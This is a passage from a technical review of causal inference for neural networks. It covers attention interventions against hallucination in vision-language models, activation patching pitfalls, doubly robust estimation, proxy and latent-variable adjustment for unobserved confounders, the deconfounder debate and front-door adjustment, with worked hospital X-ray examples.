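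Zhou and colleagues describe this as backdoor adjustment, with the model's built-in priors as the confounder of attention and output. Their appendix derives the formula as a sum over values of the priors, but the decoding rule contains no such sum. The priors, like the pretrained knowledge in few-shot learning, have a single value, so there is nothing to sum over. The sum is also unnecessary because the method sets attention directly. CausalMM computes an effect for one input at a time, and random attention was the preferred baseline in the ablation experiments because it improved performance most.

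The table gives LLaVA-1.5's accuracy, averaged over three datasets, on POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if an object is in an image. VCD similarly subtracts the outputs for a distorted image from those for the original, but without the causal derivation. AGLA is another existing method.

| Questions | Ordinary decoding | VCD | AGLA | CausalMM, both parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random objects | 83.72 | 86.05 | 88.54 | 88.79 |
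| Popular objects | 79.73 | 81.52 | 85.14 | 85.06 |
| Adversarial objects | 76.02 | 77.84 | 81.13 | 80.36 |

CausalMM improves on ordinary decoding by a substantial 4 to 5 points. The gain is smallest on the adversarial questions, where AGLA does slightly better. It was also smallest there with another model, InstructBLIP, and *Causal-LLaVA* showed the same pattern. When GPT-4o graded free-form answers, the overall score rose only from 84.7 to 85.0.

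Later methods keep the intervention and change what it acts on. *Causally-Grounded Dual-Path Attention Intervention for Object Hallucination Mitigation in LVLMs* (2025) treats attention as a mediator and contrasts a run that favours the image with one that favours the text. In its graph, the priors affect the output only through attention, whereas the graph of Zhou and colleagues also has a direct arrow from language priors to output. The graph with the direct arrow is more plausible, since the same weights that hold the priors also turn the attended information into words. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Causal Route Gating* (2026) estimates the effects of separate routes within an attention head and uses the estimates to weaken those through which language priors dominate. *ViD* (2026) estimates the effects of visual and language attention to reduce gender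 bias.

Interventions can also separate rival explanations. Some models answer "yes" too readily, and a common explanation is that they attend too little to the image. *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (2026) argues that the system prompt, the standing instructions before the user's input, draws attention away from both the image and the question. Under the first explanation, raising attention to the image should work best, whereas under the second, moving attention away from the system prompt should work best, even if some of it goes to the text. Testing only one intervention cannot distinguish the two explanations, even if it improves accuracy.

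Intervening on other components is also a useful control. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) examined pictures that contradict what a model knows. Strengthening the attention heads that favour stored knowledge and weakening those that favour the picture raised the share of answers matching that knowledge to 74%, and the reverse change lowered it to 16%. The study also applied the same changes to 100 randomly chosen heads to test whether any disturbance of that size would have a similar effect.

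### Unnatural activations, hidden opposites and redundant causes

Overwriting a feature can put the network into a state that no real input produces. Mueller repeats an example in which the activations of two neurons always lie on a circle. Their mean is the centre of the circle, which never occurs. Patching has the same problem. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, consider natural activations that fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from the point (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc, 1.41 from its centre. They prove that, for almost every shape, patching single coordinates eventually produces activations outside the natural range. They also found measurable departures in three widely used intervention methods.

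Some departures from natural activations are harmless, since later layers may ignore the direction in which the activation moved. Others switch on pathways that are inactive on natural inputs, so the output may change as the researcher predicted but for a reason unrelated to normal processing. Grant and colleagues reduced the departures by adding a training objective that keeps the altered activations close to natural ones, which left behavioural accuracy unchanged in a language model with 7 billion parameters. They present the method as only a first step. Random attention weights, CausalMM's best baseline, are an obvious candidate for the same check.

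Averaging can also hide effects. If a feature raises the pneumonia score by 0.2 on adults' X-rays and lowers it by 0.2 on children's, and the dataset has equal numbers of both, its ATE is zero. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make the related point in *Position* that an average change over a set of prompts does not show what a component did on any single prompt. Unlike in a clinical trial, a researcher can run a network on the same input with and without the intervention, so reporting the spread of the individual differences takes almost no extra work.

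Intervening on one unit at a time also misses redundant causes. Suppose a network outputs 0.62 if either of two units detects an opacity and 0.18 if neither does. Both units fire on an image with an opacity, so switching off either one changes nothing and its estimated effect is zero. Switching off both lowers the output by 0.44. Similarly, a backup unit may become active only after the researcher disables the main one. Language models contain such backups, but Mueller notes that nobody had yet shown units in a large language model that are fully redundant at the same time. The effects of different units usually add up, so each can be detected.

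Testing every combination of components is impossible in a large network. Mueller recommends also turning components on for inputs where they are normally inactive. In the example, turning on either unit for an image without an opacity raises the output from 0.18 to 0.62, so this test finds both units.

### Audits of causal claims

The effect of overwriting a component is well defined, but researchers usually want to claim more, for example that the network normally uses that component to solve the task. That claim requires identification assumptions, the conditions under which the measured effect determines whether the claim is true. For activation patching, researchers must assume, among other things, that the patch does not activate a normally inactive pathway and that the tested components cover every route to the output.

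In a different paper also called *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) looked for such assumptions in ten papers on the internal mechanisms of neural networks. None had a section stating them, six discussed them in part, and four did not discuss them explicitly. Five papers treated a success measure, such as how well a proposed mechanism reproduces the network's behaviour, as sufficient support for a causal claim, and three more did so in part. None included a test that could have falsified the assumptions.

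A second audit of 30 papers also found no section on identification assumptions. This adds little, because the two coders read only titles, abstracts and basic details, so they could not see whether the full papers had such a section. They also agreed only weakly on how far the papers disclosed assumptions. The figure of zero out of ten is more informative, although Lin and Liu chose those papers deliberately and only one person coded them.

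Joshi and colleagues sorted 185 claims from 50 papers, along with the methods behind them, into three levels: association, the effect of an intervention, and what would have happened in a specific case. A claim such as "the model encodes X" belongs to the third level, but a classifier that predicts X from the activations shows only an association. They found that 53.5% of the claims (95% interval 44% to 63%) were worded more strongly than the method supports.

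That figure falls to 47% if phrases like "the circuit" are read as mere naming conventions. A language model did the original coding under human supervision, and when seven models repeated it with fixed instructions, their figures ranged from 34% to 66%. Joshi and colleagues caution that the result is about wording and does not show that the underlying findings are unreliable. It is still a reason to read "causes" in such papers as "changed the output when we overwrote it, on these inputs", unless the authors argue for a stronger claim.

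### The doubly robust estimator

When the treatment is something that happened in the world, nobody can rerun the case without it. Below, T is the treatment, which in the hospital example is the opacity feature that earlier sections called M. M now stands for a representation that contains information about the confounder.

The simplest estimator fits a model g(t,c) of the average outcome and then averages g(1,c) − g(0,c) over all cases. *A Neural Mean Embedding Approach for Back-door and Front-door Adjustment* (Xu and Gretton, 2022) does this with learned features of both the treatment and the recorded adjustment variable. Its outcome model is linear in the adjustment variable's features and has no softmax, so averaging the features first gives exactly the same answer as averaging the predictions. In NWGM, this shortcut is only approximate.

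A doubly robust estimator adds a correction based on the propensity score, written e(c) below. Each case receives the score

g(1,C) − g(0,C) + T (A − g(1,C)) / e(C) − (1 − T)(A − g(0,C)) / (1 − e(C))

and the estimate is the average score. The added terms take the errors of the outcome model and weight them by the inverse probability of the treatment the case received.

Suppose the outcome model ignores the hospital and predicts a pneumonia probability of 0.62 for images with the opacity and 0.18 for images without it. Among the images with the opacity, Hospital 1 has 280 pneumonia labels instead of the predicted 248. Dividing the difference of 32 by 0.8, the share of Hospital 1's images with the opacity, gives 40. Hospital 0 has 30 labels instead of the predicted 62, and dividing −32 by its share of 0.2 gives −160. The sum is −120, or −0.12 per image over all 1,000 images, which lowers 0.62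 to 0.50. The same correction for images without the opacity raises 0.18 to 0.30, so the estimated effect is 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20, which is correct.

| Outcome model | Propensity score | Outcome model alone | Weighting alone | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| correct | correct | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| ignores the hospital | correct | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| correct | ignores the hospital | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
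| ignores the hospital | ignores the hospital | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| halfway to correct | halfway to correct | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.28 |

The estimate is right if either model is right, which explains the name. If both are somewhat wrong, the remaining error depends on the product of the two errors. For the average outcome under treatment, with ĝ and ê for the fitted models, it is

E[(g − ĝ)(e − ê) / ê]

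This is useful with machine-learning models, whose errors often shrink slowly as the number of cases n grows. If the errors of both models shrink like n^(−1/4), their product shrinks like n^(−1/2), the usual rate for the error of a simple average.

The estimator does not correct for a missing confounder, because the outcome model and the propensity model both lack that variable. Poor overlap also makes the estimate unstable, because the correction divides by the propensity score e and by 1 − e, either of which can be close to zero.

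### What pretrained features must preserve

Often the confounder is recorded only inside an image or a text. A doctor who sees a severe fracture on an X-ray is more likely to choose surgery, and a severe fracture also heals less well. If nobody wrote down the severity, the X-ray still shows it. Schulte, Rügamer and Nagler (2025), in *Adjustment for Confounding using Pre-Trained Representations*, study what happens when an analyst passes the image through a network trained on other data, takes the last-layer features M, and adjusts for M instead of C. (The paper prints a plus sign before the last term of the doubly robust score. With a plus, the second row of the table would stay at 0.44.)

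The image must predate the treatment and contain everything needed for adjustment. The features must then satisfy

E[E[A|T = t, M]] = E[E[A|T = t, image]]

for both values of t. This condition, called P-validity, is both necessary and sufficient for M to be a valid adjustment set. It allows the network to discard a great deal. For example, the features can omit details that influenced only the doctor's choice or only the recovery. Stricter conditions require the features to predict the outcome as well as the full image does, or to leave no further connection between image and outcome once the treatment is known.

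If the features lose part of the confounder, the estimate is biased. van Veen (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Confounding Bias in Feature Representations*, gives the size of the bias, using a formula by D'Amour and Franks with a sign corrected:

bias = E[ Cov(A₁, T | M) / e(M) + Cov(A₀, T | M) / (1 − e(M)) ]

Here A₁ and A₀ are the outcomes a case would have with and without the treatment, Cov is the covariance, and e(M) is the probability of treatment given the features. The covariances are zero if treatment is independent of A₁ and A₀ among cases with the same features.

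In the hospital example, the formula shows how much information about C the features must contain. Suppose M contains only a guess at the hospital, and the guess is equally accurate for both hospitals.

| Share of images for which M gives the right hospital | Bias | Estimated ATE (true value 0.20) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no information) | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| 80% | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| 95% | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.21 |

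If a classifier identifies the hospital correctly 95% of the time, adjusting for its prediction still leaves about a quarter of the confounding.

Analysts usually cannot compute this bias from real data, because they observe only one of the two outcomes in each case. In simulations, where both are known, van Veen found the formula a suitable measure, and representation-learning methods that kept this bias low estimated the ATE better. Analysts with real data have to argue that the features retain the confounder, for example by checking that the features predict a severity score that doctors recorded for some patients.

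### Features fixed only up to a transformation

Even features that contain all the necessary information have no fixed coordinates. The next layer of a pretrained network multiplies M by a weight matrix V and adds a constant b. For any invertible matrix Q,

V M + b = (V Q⁻¹)(Q M) + b

so a network with the features QM and the weights VQ⁻¹ gives the same output. Q can rotate, rescale or mix the features, and the network's output cannot tell us which version is the "real" one.

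This matters for the choice of the models g and e. If the outcome depends on only one of two features, then after a 45-degree rotation it depends on both equally. A method that assumes only a few features matter, such as the lasso, may work before the rotation and fail after it. A random forest may too, because it splits the data on one feature at a time. Schulte and colleagues prove that almost every transformation destroys sparsity (the outcome depending on few features) and additivity (each feature contributing separately).

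The smoothness of the outcome function and the intrinsic dimension of the features also survive. Smoothness is the number of derivatives s that the function has, and intrinsic dimension is the number of directions in which the features really vary. With n samples and d features, the best achievable error generally shrinks like n^(−s/(2s+d)), so the function needs at least d/2 derivatives to reach the n^(−1/4) rate required by the doubly robust estimator. For the 1,024 features of an X-ray network that would be 512 derivatives, which is unrealistic. Schulte and colleagues estimated that these features vary in only about 12 directions, and neural networks can adapt to this smaller number, which reduces the requirement to about 6.

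For text or larger image collections even this may be too much, so they also assume that g and e are built from simpler functions with few inputs each. Let s be the smoothness of one of these functions and p its number of inputs. Their main condition is that the smallest ratio s/p in the outcome model, multiplied by the smallest s/p in the propensity model, exceeds 1/4. This holds if every function, including the map from the features to the first inputs, has fewer than 2s inputs.

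If the smoothness conditions hold, along with P-validity, overlap and some limits on extreme values, the estimate's error is approximately normal, so ordinary confidence intervals are valid. This result also requires cross-fitting, which means splitting the data into parts and scoring each part with models fitted on the others. Analysts cannot check the smoothness conditions directly on a dataset.

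### Experiments with reviews and X-rays

Schulte and colleagues tested the theory on 50,000 film reviews, represented by 768 features from the language model BERT, and on 5,863 chest X-rays of children, with features from a network pretrained on other chest X-rays. They kept the real texts and images but simulated the treatment and the outcome, so they knew the true effect. For instance, children with pneumonia were more likely to get the treatment and had worse outcomes, which makes the treatment look worse than it is.

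The unadjusted estimate was strongly biased, and so were the estimates from every type of outcome model used alone. The doubly robust estimator also failed with the lasso and with random forests. With ordinary linear models, which are unaffected by rotations of the features, the doubly robust estimator was nearly unbiased and its confidence intervals covered the true value well. For a more complicated confounder, only the doubly robust estimator with neural networks gave valid intervals.

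On 500 X-rays, the estimator with pretrained features was unbiased, but one that trained its own five-layer image network from scratch was biased.

These experiments test the estimation step much more than the assumption about the features. A network pretrained on chest X-rays should retain signs of pneumonia, and Schulte and colleagues constructed the more complicated confounder from the pretrained features. In a real study, the confounder might be a detail that was not useful for pretraining, so the features may not retain it.

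### Using a generative model's internal representation

Imai and Nakamura (2026), in *Leveraging Generative Artificial Intelligence for Causal Inference with Unstructured Data*, try to make that assumption hold by construction. They prompt an open generative model to reproduce each text or image and record the internal representation it uses to do so. Since the output is a fixed function of this representation, the representation must contain all the information in the output.

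Keeping everything creates an overlap problem. In the hospital example the treatment is the opacity, and a complete representation of the image shows whether there is one, so no two images with the same representation would differ in treatment. Imai and Nakamura therefore train a network to compress M into a smaller summary f(M), called a deconfounder, that satisfies

E[A|T, M] = E[A|T, f(M)]

The network has one shared part, which computes f(M), and a separate output for each treatment group. Because the network is trained only to predict the outcome, f(M) can leave out information that predicts the treatment but not the outcome. The next step is to fit the propensity score on f(M) and apply the doubly robust procedure.

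The main application estimates how having a post censored on Weibo, a Chinese social network, affects the user over the next four weeks. The data comprise 75,324 posts by 4,155 users. Censored posts differ in content from others, so the text is a confounder. Averaged over the posts that were actually censored, the estimates show that censorship reduced later posting, an effect that the original study, which matched similar texts, had not found. They also show a much larger increase in later censorship than the original study estimated.

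The choice of representation changed the conclusion. Two generative models of different sizes gave similar results, and features from a modern text-embedding model gave mostly similar ones. With Sentence-BERT, an older text-embedding model, the estimate for later censorship had the opposite sign.

As a check, Imai and Nakamura added the share of censorship-related keywords in each post as another confounder. This should change the estimate little if their method has already adjusted for the text. The estimate for later censorship changed by 0.7% on the full data and by 19.6% on the 879 posts of the matched sample. The original matching method's estimate changed by 20.2% on that sample. Much of their method's advantage on this outcome therefore comes from being able to use all the posts.

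Another application is testing whether night-time makes protest photographs look more violent to human raters. Night-time pictures more often show fire and confrontations, which confound the comparison. Adjusting with the internal representation of an image generator cut the estimated effect by more than half, whereas the same procedure applied to the raw pixels gave a much larger effect. The pixels contain everything in the image too, so a complete representation must also be compact enough for a network to learn the deconfounder from the available data.

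A simulation shows how hard that step is. Each of its 200 datasets had 5,000 cases, 4,096 features and a true effect of 1. Only 16 features determined the treatment, and the others influenced the outcome.

| Estimator | Average absolute error | Share of 95% intervals containing the true effect |
|---|---|---|
| Deconfounder, network of suitable size | 1.69 | 0.965 |
| Deconfounder, oversized network | 3.27 | 0.760 |
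| DragonNet, an earlier neural method | 3.44 | 0.850 |
| Doubly robust estimator on all features | 4.39 | 0.560 |

The deconfounder did best, but its typical error was still larger than the effect, and it lost most of its advantage when the network was too large. Imai and Nakamura knew the right size because they had designed the data. For real data, they recommend choosing the network that best predicts the outcome on new cases, since information related only to the treatment should not improve that prediction. The guarantee also covers only confounders that appear in the text or image. If censors watched certain users for reasons that never appear in their posts, no representation of the posts can adjust for those reasons.

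## Confounders that are not observed

Confounder dictionaries are guesses at the unrecorded values of C. Causal inference offers several other methods, each of which replaces the missing record with an assumption that the analyst must defend. In the examples below, M is again the opacity feature, A is the pneumonia label and C is the hospital.

### Why more data do not help

Suppose the hospital names are missing from the archive of 1,000 X-rays. The analyst can still count the pneumonia labels, which appear on 310 of the 500 images with the opacity feature and 90 of the 500 without it. The table shows three models that would produce these counts. In the two models with a confounder, each hospital supplies half of the images, and the feature appears in 80% of the images from Hospital 1 and 20% of those from Hospital 0.

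| What influences the label | P(A = 1\|M = 1) | P(A = 1\|M = 0) | P(A = 1\|do(M = 1)) | P(A = 1\|do(M = 0)) | ATE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature and hospital, as in the original example | 0.62 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Feature only | 0.62 | 0.18 | 0.62 | 0.18 | 0.44 |
| Hospital only, with rates of 0.767 and 0.033 | 0.62 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |

A million more X-rays would make the estimates of 0.62 and 0.18 more precise, but all three models predict exactly those values, so the effect is not identifiable.

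The counts do rule out some effects. If someone gave the opacity feature to the 500 images that lack it, anywhere from none to all of them might get the pneumonia label, so P(A = 1|do(M = 1)) lies between 0.31 and 0.81. By the same reasoning, P(A = 1|do(M = 0)) lies between 0.09 and 0.59, so the ATE lies between −0.28 and 0.72. For a yes-or-no treatment and outcome, this interval always has a width of 1 and contains zero, and narrowing it requires an assumption.

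### One imperfect record

A proxy (W) is a recorded variable that is related to the unrecorded confounder. Suppose the archive has a hospital record that is right for 90% of the images, with random errors. Adjusting for it gives 0.556 with the feature and 0.244 without it, a difference of 0.312. The 10% error rate leaves almost half of the confounding in place.

The errors do so much damage because they are unevenly distributed between images with and without the opacity feature. Among the images recorded as Hospital 0, 31% of those with the feature really come from Hospital 1, compared with 3% of those without it. Comparing images with and without the feature within a recorded hospital therefore still partly compares the two hospitals.

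Miao, Geng and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2016), in their review of proxy adjustment in *Identifying Causal Effects With Proxy Variables of an Unmeasured Confounder*, note that adjusting for a proxy generally reduces the bias if the confounder has two values and the proxy's errors are unrelated to treatment and outcome. With more than two values, reducing the bias seems to require further conditions. The adjustment does not remove the bias completely in either case.

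An analyst who knows how the record goes wrong can remove the rest. Vollmer, Pfister and Weichwald (2026), in *Identifying Causal Effects Using a Single Proxy Variable*, call the probabilities P(W|C) the error mechanism. The record assigns 255 of the pneumonia images with the feature to Hospital 1 and 55 to Hospital 0. If n₁ and n₀ are the true numbers, then

0.9 n₁ + 0.1 n₀ = 255

0.1 n₁ + 0.9 n₀ = 55

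The solution is n₁ = 280 and n₀ = 30, the counts in the original table. Solving the same equations for the other groups of images recovers the whole table, and the backdoor formula then gives 0.50 and 0.30.

The estimated ATE depends heavily on the error rate the analyst assumes. It is 0.27 at a rate of 5% and 0.06 at 15%. Both rates are wrong, but neither produces an impossible count that would reveal the mistake. The analyst therefore needs a good estimate of the error rate, for instance from staff who trace the true hospital of a few hundred images.

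Vollmer and colleagues prove that a single proxy W is enough if its error mechanism is known and complete, meaning that different distributions of the confounder C always produce different distributions of W. A discrete proxy must have at least as many values as the confounder. For a continuous proxy, they assume W = b(C) + noise, where b is one-to-one and the noise is independent of C. The noise must also satisfy a technical condition that the normal distribution and many other common ones meet. A proxy that depends only on the square of C fails, because C = 2 and C = −2 give the same distribution of W.

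They also assume that W has no connection to M or A except through C. A hospital name that a classifier guesses from the pixels may violate this assumption, since the classifier could make more mistakes on images with an opacity.

### Two or three records

A second proxy can take the place of known error rates. Suppose the archive has two hospital records, W₁ and W₂, each right for 90% of the images and with unrelated errors. The formula of Miao and colleagues averages the label rates for the two values of W₁, but with adjusted weights:

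P(a|do(m)) = h₁ P(a|m, W₁ = 1) + h₀ P(a|m, W₁ = 0)

h₁ = [P(W₂ = 1) − P(W₂ = 1|m, W₁ = 0)] / [P(W₂ = 1|m, W₁ = 1) − P(W₂ = 1|m, W₁ = 0)]

and h₀ = 1 − h₁. For images with the opacity feature, the calculation goes as follows:

1. W₂ names Hospital 1 for 87.8% of the images that W₁ assigns to Hospital 1, and for 34.6% of those that W₁ assigns to Hospital 0.
2. In the whole archive, W₂ names Hospital 1 for 50% of the images.
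3. The weights 0.289 and 0.711 turn 87.8% and 34.6% into an average of 50%.
4. The same weights turn the pneumonia rates for the two values of W₁, 0.689 and 0.423, into an average of 0.50.

Images without the feature give 0.30. The method works because W₂ depends only on the hospital. If a weighted group of images has the same share of W₂ = 1 as the whole archive, it also has the same share of images from Hospital 1, so the groups no longer differ in their mix of hospitals. The method does not require knowing how often either record is wrong.

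The formula requires W₁ to be independent of A given M and C, and W₂ to be independent of M and W₁ given C. If a clerk had copied W₂ from W₁, the weights would be 0.5 and 0.5, and the result would again be 0.312. Both proxies must also be related to the confounder and have at least as many values as it does. Analysts can check whether the two proxies are related at each value of M, but they cannot check the independence conditions, which involve the unobserved C. If the proxies have too few values, Miao and colleagues show that it is sometimes still possible to test whether M has any effect.

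For continuous variables, the weights become a function h that solves

P(a|w₁,m) = ∫ h(w₂,m,a) p(w₂|w₁,m) dw₂

Averaging h over the distribution of W₂ then gives P(a|do(m)). Solving such an equation from a finite sample is hard without strong assumptions about the form of the distributions.

Analysts may struggle to find one proxy for each of these roles. *Causal Inference with Categorical Unobserved Confounder via Mixture Learning* (Saha, Bates and Shah, 2026) removes the roles and instead requires at least three proxies that are independent of one another given C. All of these proxies may directly influence the treatment and the outcome, but C must have a limited number of values.

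The third proxy matters because two proxies supply too few frequencies to determine the unknowns. With two hospitals and two yes-or-no records, there are five unknowns (the share of Hospital 1 and each record's rate in each hospital) but only three independent frequencies. A third record raises the number of unknowns to seven, and the eight possible combinations of records supply seven independent frequencies, which is just enough.

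Saha and colleagues use a tensor decomposition to split the joint distribution of the proxies into one component per value of C. They then compute the probability of each value of C for every case and use these probabilities as weights in regressions for the treatment and the outcome. Finally, they average over C and the proxies. On data about mothers' smoking and birth weight, the method found a confounder with three values, which they interpret as socioeconomic classes.

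Independence given C is the condition that is hard to meet with patient data. The healthcare example uses scans, vital signs and clinical notes as proxies for a patient's disease severity. But age also affects all three, so they would remain related among patients with equally severe disease. Three blocks of features from one image would be even further from independent, because everything visible in the image affects all of them.

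### Latent-variable models

One can also try to reconstruct the confounder with a neural network. The best-known method of this kind is the causal effect variational autoencoder (CEVAE; Louizos et al., 2017). An encoder network estimates a vector C for each case from W, M and A. Three decoder networks then predict W from C, M from C, and A from M and C. Training rewards accurate predictions and penalises the encoder when its distribution over C is far from a standard normal. To estimate P(A|do(M)), the analyst draws many vectors from the standard normal, passes each to the decoder for A with the chosen value of M, and averages the outputs.

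*A Critical Look at the Consistency of Causal Estimation with Deep Latent Variable Models* (Rissanen and Marttinen, 2021) tested whether the estimates approach the true effect as the sample grows.

| Data | Result |
|---|---|
| All variables normal, linear relations | estimates approached the truth |
| All variables yes-or-no | estimates stayed wrong, while the formula for two proxies approached the truth |
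| Linear data with a near-copy of each proxy added | same result as adjusting for the proxies directly |
| Infant-health data with one covariate hidden | same result as adjusting for the proxies directly |
| Images of digits as proxies | no stable estimate after 500 rounds of training |

The model failed in the binary case because it assumed a normally distributed confounder. A version with a binary confounder could get the right answer, but it sometimes got stuck on a poor solution.

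The near-copies cause a different failure. The network is rewarded twice for reconstructing a proxy and its copy, so it uses its latent vector to store the proxies instead of the confounder. Halving the weight of the reconstruction reward restored the correct effect. Lowering it further produced wrong answers again, and at zero the network made no adjustment. For the digit images, a weight of 0.05 gave almost exactly the right effect, but 0.1 and 0.01 did not, and for the infant-health data no weight was consistently right. Rissanen and Marttinen could find the best weight only because they had simulated the treatments and outcomes and knew the true effect. An analyst working with real images does not know the true effect, and reconstructing the pixels accurately is not evidence that the latent vector is the confounder.

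The method also depends on the causal graph being right. In the hospital example, an ATE of 0.20 is correct if W is a faulty copy of the true hospital. If the record itself were the confounder, for example because it determined which scanner settings and labelling rules staff used, the correct ATE would be 0.312. The joint distribution of W, M and A is the same in both cases.

### The deconfounder

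Wang and Blei's 2019 deconfounder uses several treatments in place of proxies. The analyst infers the hidden confounder by fitting a factor model, which estimates a variable that makes the treatments independent of one another when it is held fixed. For X-rays, the treatments might be the opacity, the brightness and the printed letter, which all vary with the hospital.

D'Amour (2019), in *On Multi-Cause Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding*, proved that this is not enough. In a linear model, the correlations among the treatments show how strongly the confounder influences the treatments, but not how strongly it influences the outcome. In one of his numerical examples, the same data were compatible with effects of the opposite sign and with effects nearly twice the true size. This range does not necessarily shrink as the number of treatments grows.

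Even a perfect factor model can leave the ATE unidentified. Suppose it correctly infers that Hospital 1 supplies half of all images, 80% of those with one pattern of features and 20% of those with another. The pneumonia rates for these patterns are 0.62 and 0.18, as before. For the first pattern, the rate in Hospital 1 must be 0.525 if all images from Hospital 0 have the pneumonia label and 0.775 if none do. Averaging over the hospitals gives any value from 0.39 to 0.76. The second pattern gives 0.11 to 0.45, so the ATE lies between −0.06 and 0.65. This range is narrower than −0.28 to 0.72 but still includes zero. By D'Amour's theorem, the effect is unidentified without restrictions on the form of the outcome model, unless P(A|do(M)) already equals P(A|M).

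With very many treatments, the analyst may be able to infer the confounder exactly for each case. In that case, each pattern of treatments occurs in only one hospital, so overlap fails, as it did with the printed letter.

D'Amour demonstrated the practical danger on 15,000 simulated cases. A weak penalty on one parameter, of a kind modellers often add for stability, determined where in the possible range the estimated effect fell. After he added two proxies, the penalty had little influence, though the estimates still varied considerably between runs.

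Wang and Blei defended the method in *The Blessings of Multiple Causes* (2019), their reply to criticism by Ogburn and colleagues, which shares its main title with the original paper. They wrote that the method requires that no unrecorded confounder affect only one treatment and that the treatments not cause one another, and that the analyst accepts more variance in exchange for less bias. They called the foundations of their work "intact". Imai and Jiang, in *Discussion of "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei* (2019), praised the work for opening a new line of research but agreed with D'Amour that identification needs further restrictions. They warned that the restrictions Wang and Blei considered for the outcome model might severely limit the method's use.

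Ogburn and colleagues then gave two short counterexamples in *Counterexamples to "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei* (2020). Wang and Blei responded in *Towards Clarifying the Theory of the Deconfounder* (2020) by adding two assumptions. In an update, Ogburn and colleagues accepted that these assumptions are enough for a factor model to control confounding, but argued that they create new problems for the theorems in the original paper. Both sides thus came to agree that the factor model alone does not justify the adjustment.

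Later work states its added restrictions explicitly. Saha and colleagues prove that three or more treatments identify the effect if the treatments are independent given a confounder with a limited number of values, and if the outcome for each confounder value is a weighted sum of known functions of the treatments. This is consistent with D'Amour's theorem, because the analyst supplies the form of the outcome model. *Shrinkage priors for Bayesian Substitute Confounders* addresses overlap by favouring factors that several treatments share. Where the data cannot support an estimate along some direction of treatment, it reports a narrower effect that excludes that direction. On Alzheimer's disease data, its inferred factors reproduced much of the adjustment that spinal fluid biomarkers provide.

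The deconfounder is poorly suited to neural network features. Features for a sheep's wool, legs and face correlate because the picture contains a sheep, so a factor model would be as likely to recover the sheep as the meadow. Adjusting for a factor that represents the sheep would remove the information the network needs. The features are also computed from the same pixels through shared layers, so they are unlikely to be independent given any single confounder.

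### The front-door formula

Front-door adjustment leaves the confounder unrecorded and uses a recorded mediator B instead. The graph has the arrows M → B → A, C → M and C → A. For the X-rays, B could be whether the radiologist marks a suspicious region before writing the diagnosis. The derivation applies the backdoor criterion twice:

1. For the effect of M on B, the only backdoor path is M ← C → A ← B. The collider A blocks it, so P(b|do(m)) = P(b|m).
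2. For the effect of B on A, the backdoor path is B ← M ← C → A. Adjusting for M blocks it, so P(a|do(b)) = Σ_m′ P(a|b,m′) P(m′).
3. M influences A only through B, so the two effects combine to

P(a|do(m)) = Σ_b P(b|m) Σ_m′ P(a|b,m′) P(m′)

Here m′ runs over all values of M, regardless of the value the analyst sets. Suppose the radiologist marks a region in 90% of the images with the feature and 10% of those without it, and the label depends on the mark and the hospital. The table gives the shares of images with the pneumonia label, and these shares are consistent with the original example.

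| | Region marked (B = 1) | No region marked (B = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present (M = 1) | 0.645 | 0.395 |
| Feature absent (M = 0) | 0.405 | 0.155 |

Half of the images have the feature, so averaging each column gives P(A = 1|do(B = 1)) = 0.525 and P(A = 1|do(B = 0)) = 0.275. Then P(A = 1|do(M = 1)) = 0.9 × 0.525 + 0.1 × 0.275 = 0.50, and P(A = 1|do(M = 0)) = 0.1 × 0.525 + 0.9 × 0.275 = 0.30. The formula gives the correct ATE of 0.20 without any record of the hospital.

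The whole effect must pass through the mediator. If half of it reached the label by another route, for example because the radiologist responds to an opacity without marking it, the formula would return 0.10. The confounder must also have no direct influence on B, which fails if one hospital's radiologists mark regions more freely. Finally, every value of B must occur with every value of M. A neural network layer breaks this last condition because it always computes the same B from the same M, so most of the terms P(a|b,m′) refer to combinations that never occur.

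Yang, Zhang and Cai (2020) use this formula in *Deconfounded Image Captioning* because they regard the pretraining data as the confounder, and captioning researchers usually have only the pretrained network. As noted earlier, the pretraining data have a single value within one experiment. The mediator consists of facts from ConceptNet, a public database of everyday knowledge, such as "apple is red". The model retrieves facts related to the image from a set of 9,590 and uses them to write the caption. The researchers apply a backdoor adjustment for the keywords they used to select the facts. The table compares versions of the captioning network.

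| Version | CIDEr-D | Captions that mention an absent object (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 125.3 | 13.7 |
| With a backdoor dictionary of 80 object classes | 126.9 | 11.2 |
| With the facts, no adjustment | 126.5 | 12.3 |
| With the facts and front-door adjustment | 127.6 | 10.5 |
| With both adjustments | 128.2 | 10.2 |

The facts alone raised CIDEr-D by 1.2 points, and the front-door adjustment added another 1.1. But the decoder, which writes the caption, also receives the features of the current image directly. The image therefore affects the caption through more than the facts, and the front-door formula does not apply. The network also replaces the averages in the formula with NWGM and attention weights, which causes the problems already described for confounder dictionaries. The gains may come from the additional inputs.

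*Neuro-Symbolic Procedural Planning with Commonsense Prompting* (Lu, Feng and colleagues, 2022) applies the front-door formula to language models that break a task such as "watch TV" into steps. The suspected confounder is again what the model learned in pretraining, for instance that televisions go with living rooms. The mediator is a prompt built from ConceptNet facts about the task. The resulting plans scored better than those of other methods, both with human raters and on automatic measures.

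The causal argument, however, has a problem under either definition of the mediator. The final prompt consists of the task, the previous steps and the facts. If the mediator is the whole prompt, it contains the task word for word, so each prompt occurs with only one task and overlap fails. If the mediator is only the facts, the task also reaches the model directly, so the facts don't carry the whole effect. Lu and colleagues state that the prompts are independent of the pretraining data because they come from a knowledge base. They do not test this, and a pretrained sentence-embedding model helps select the facts. Relevant facts in a prompt could improve a plan without removing any confounding.

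### Learned instruments

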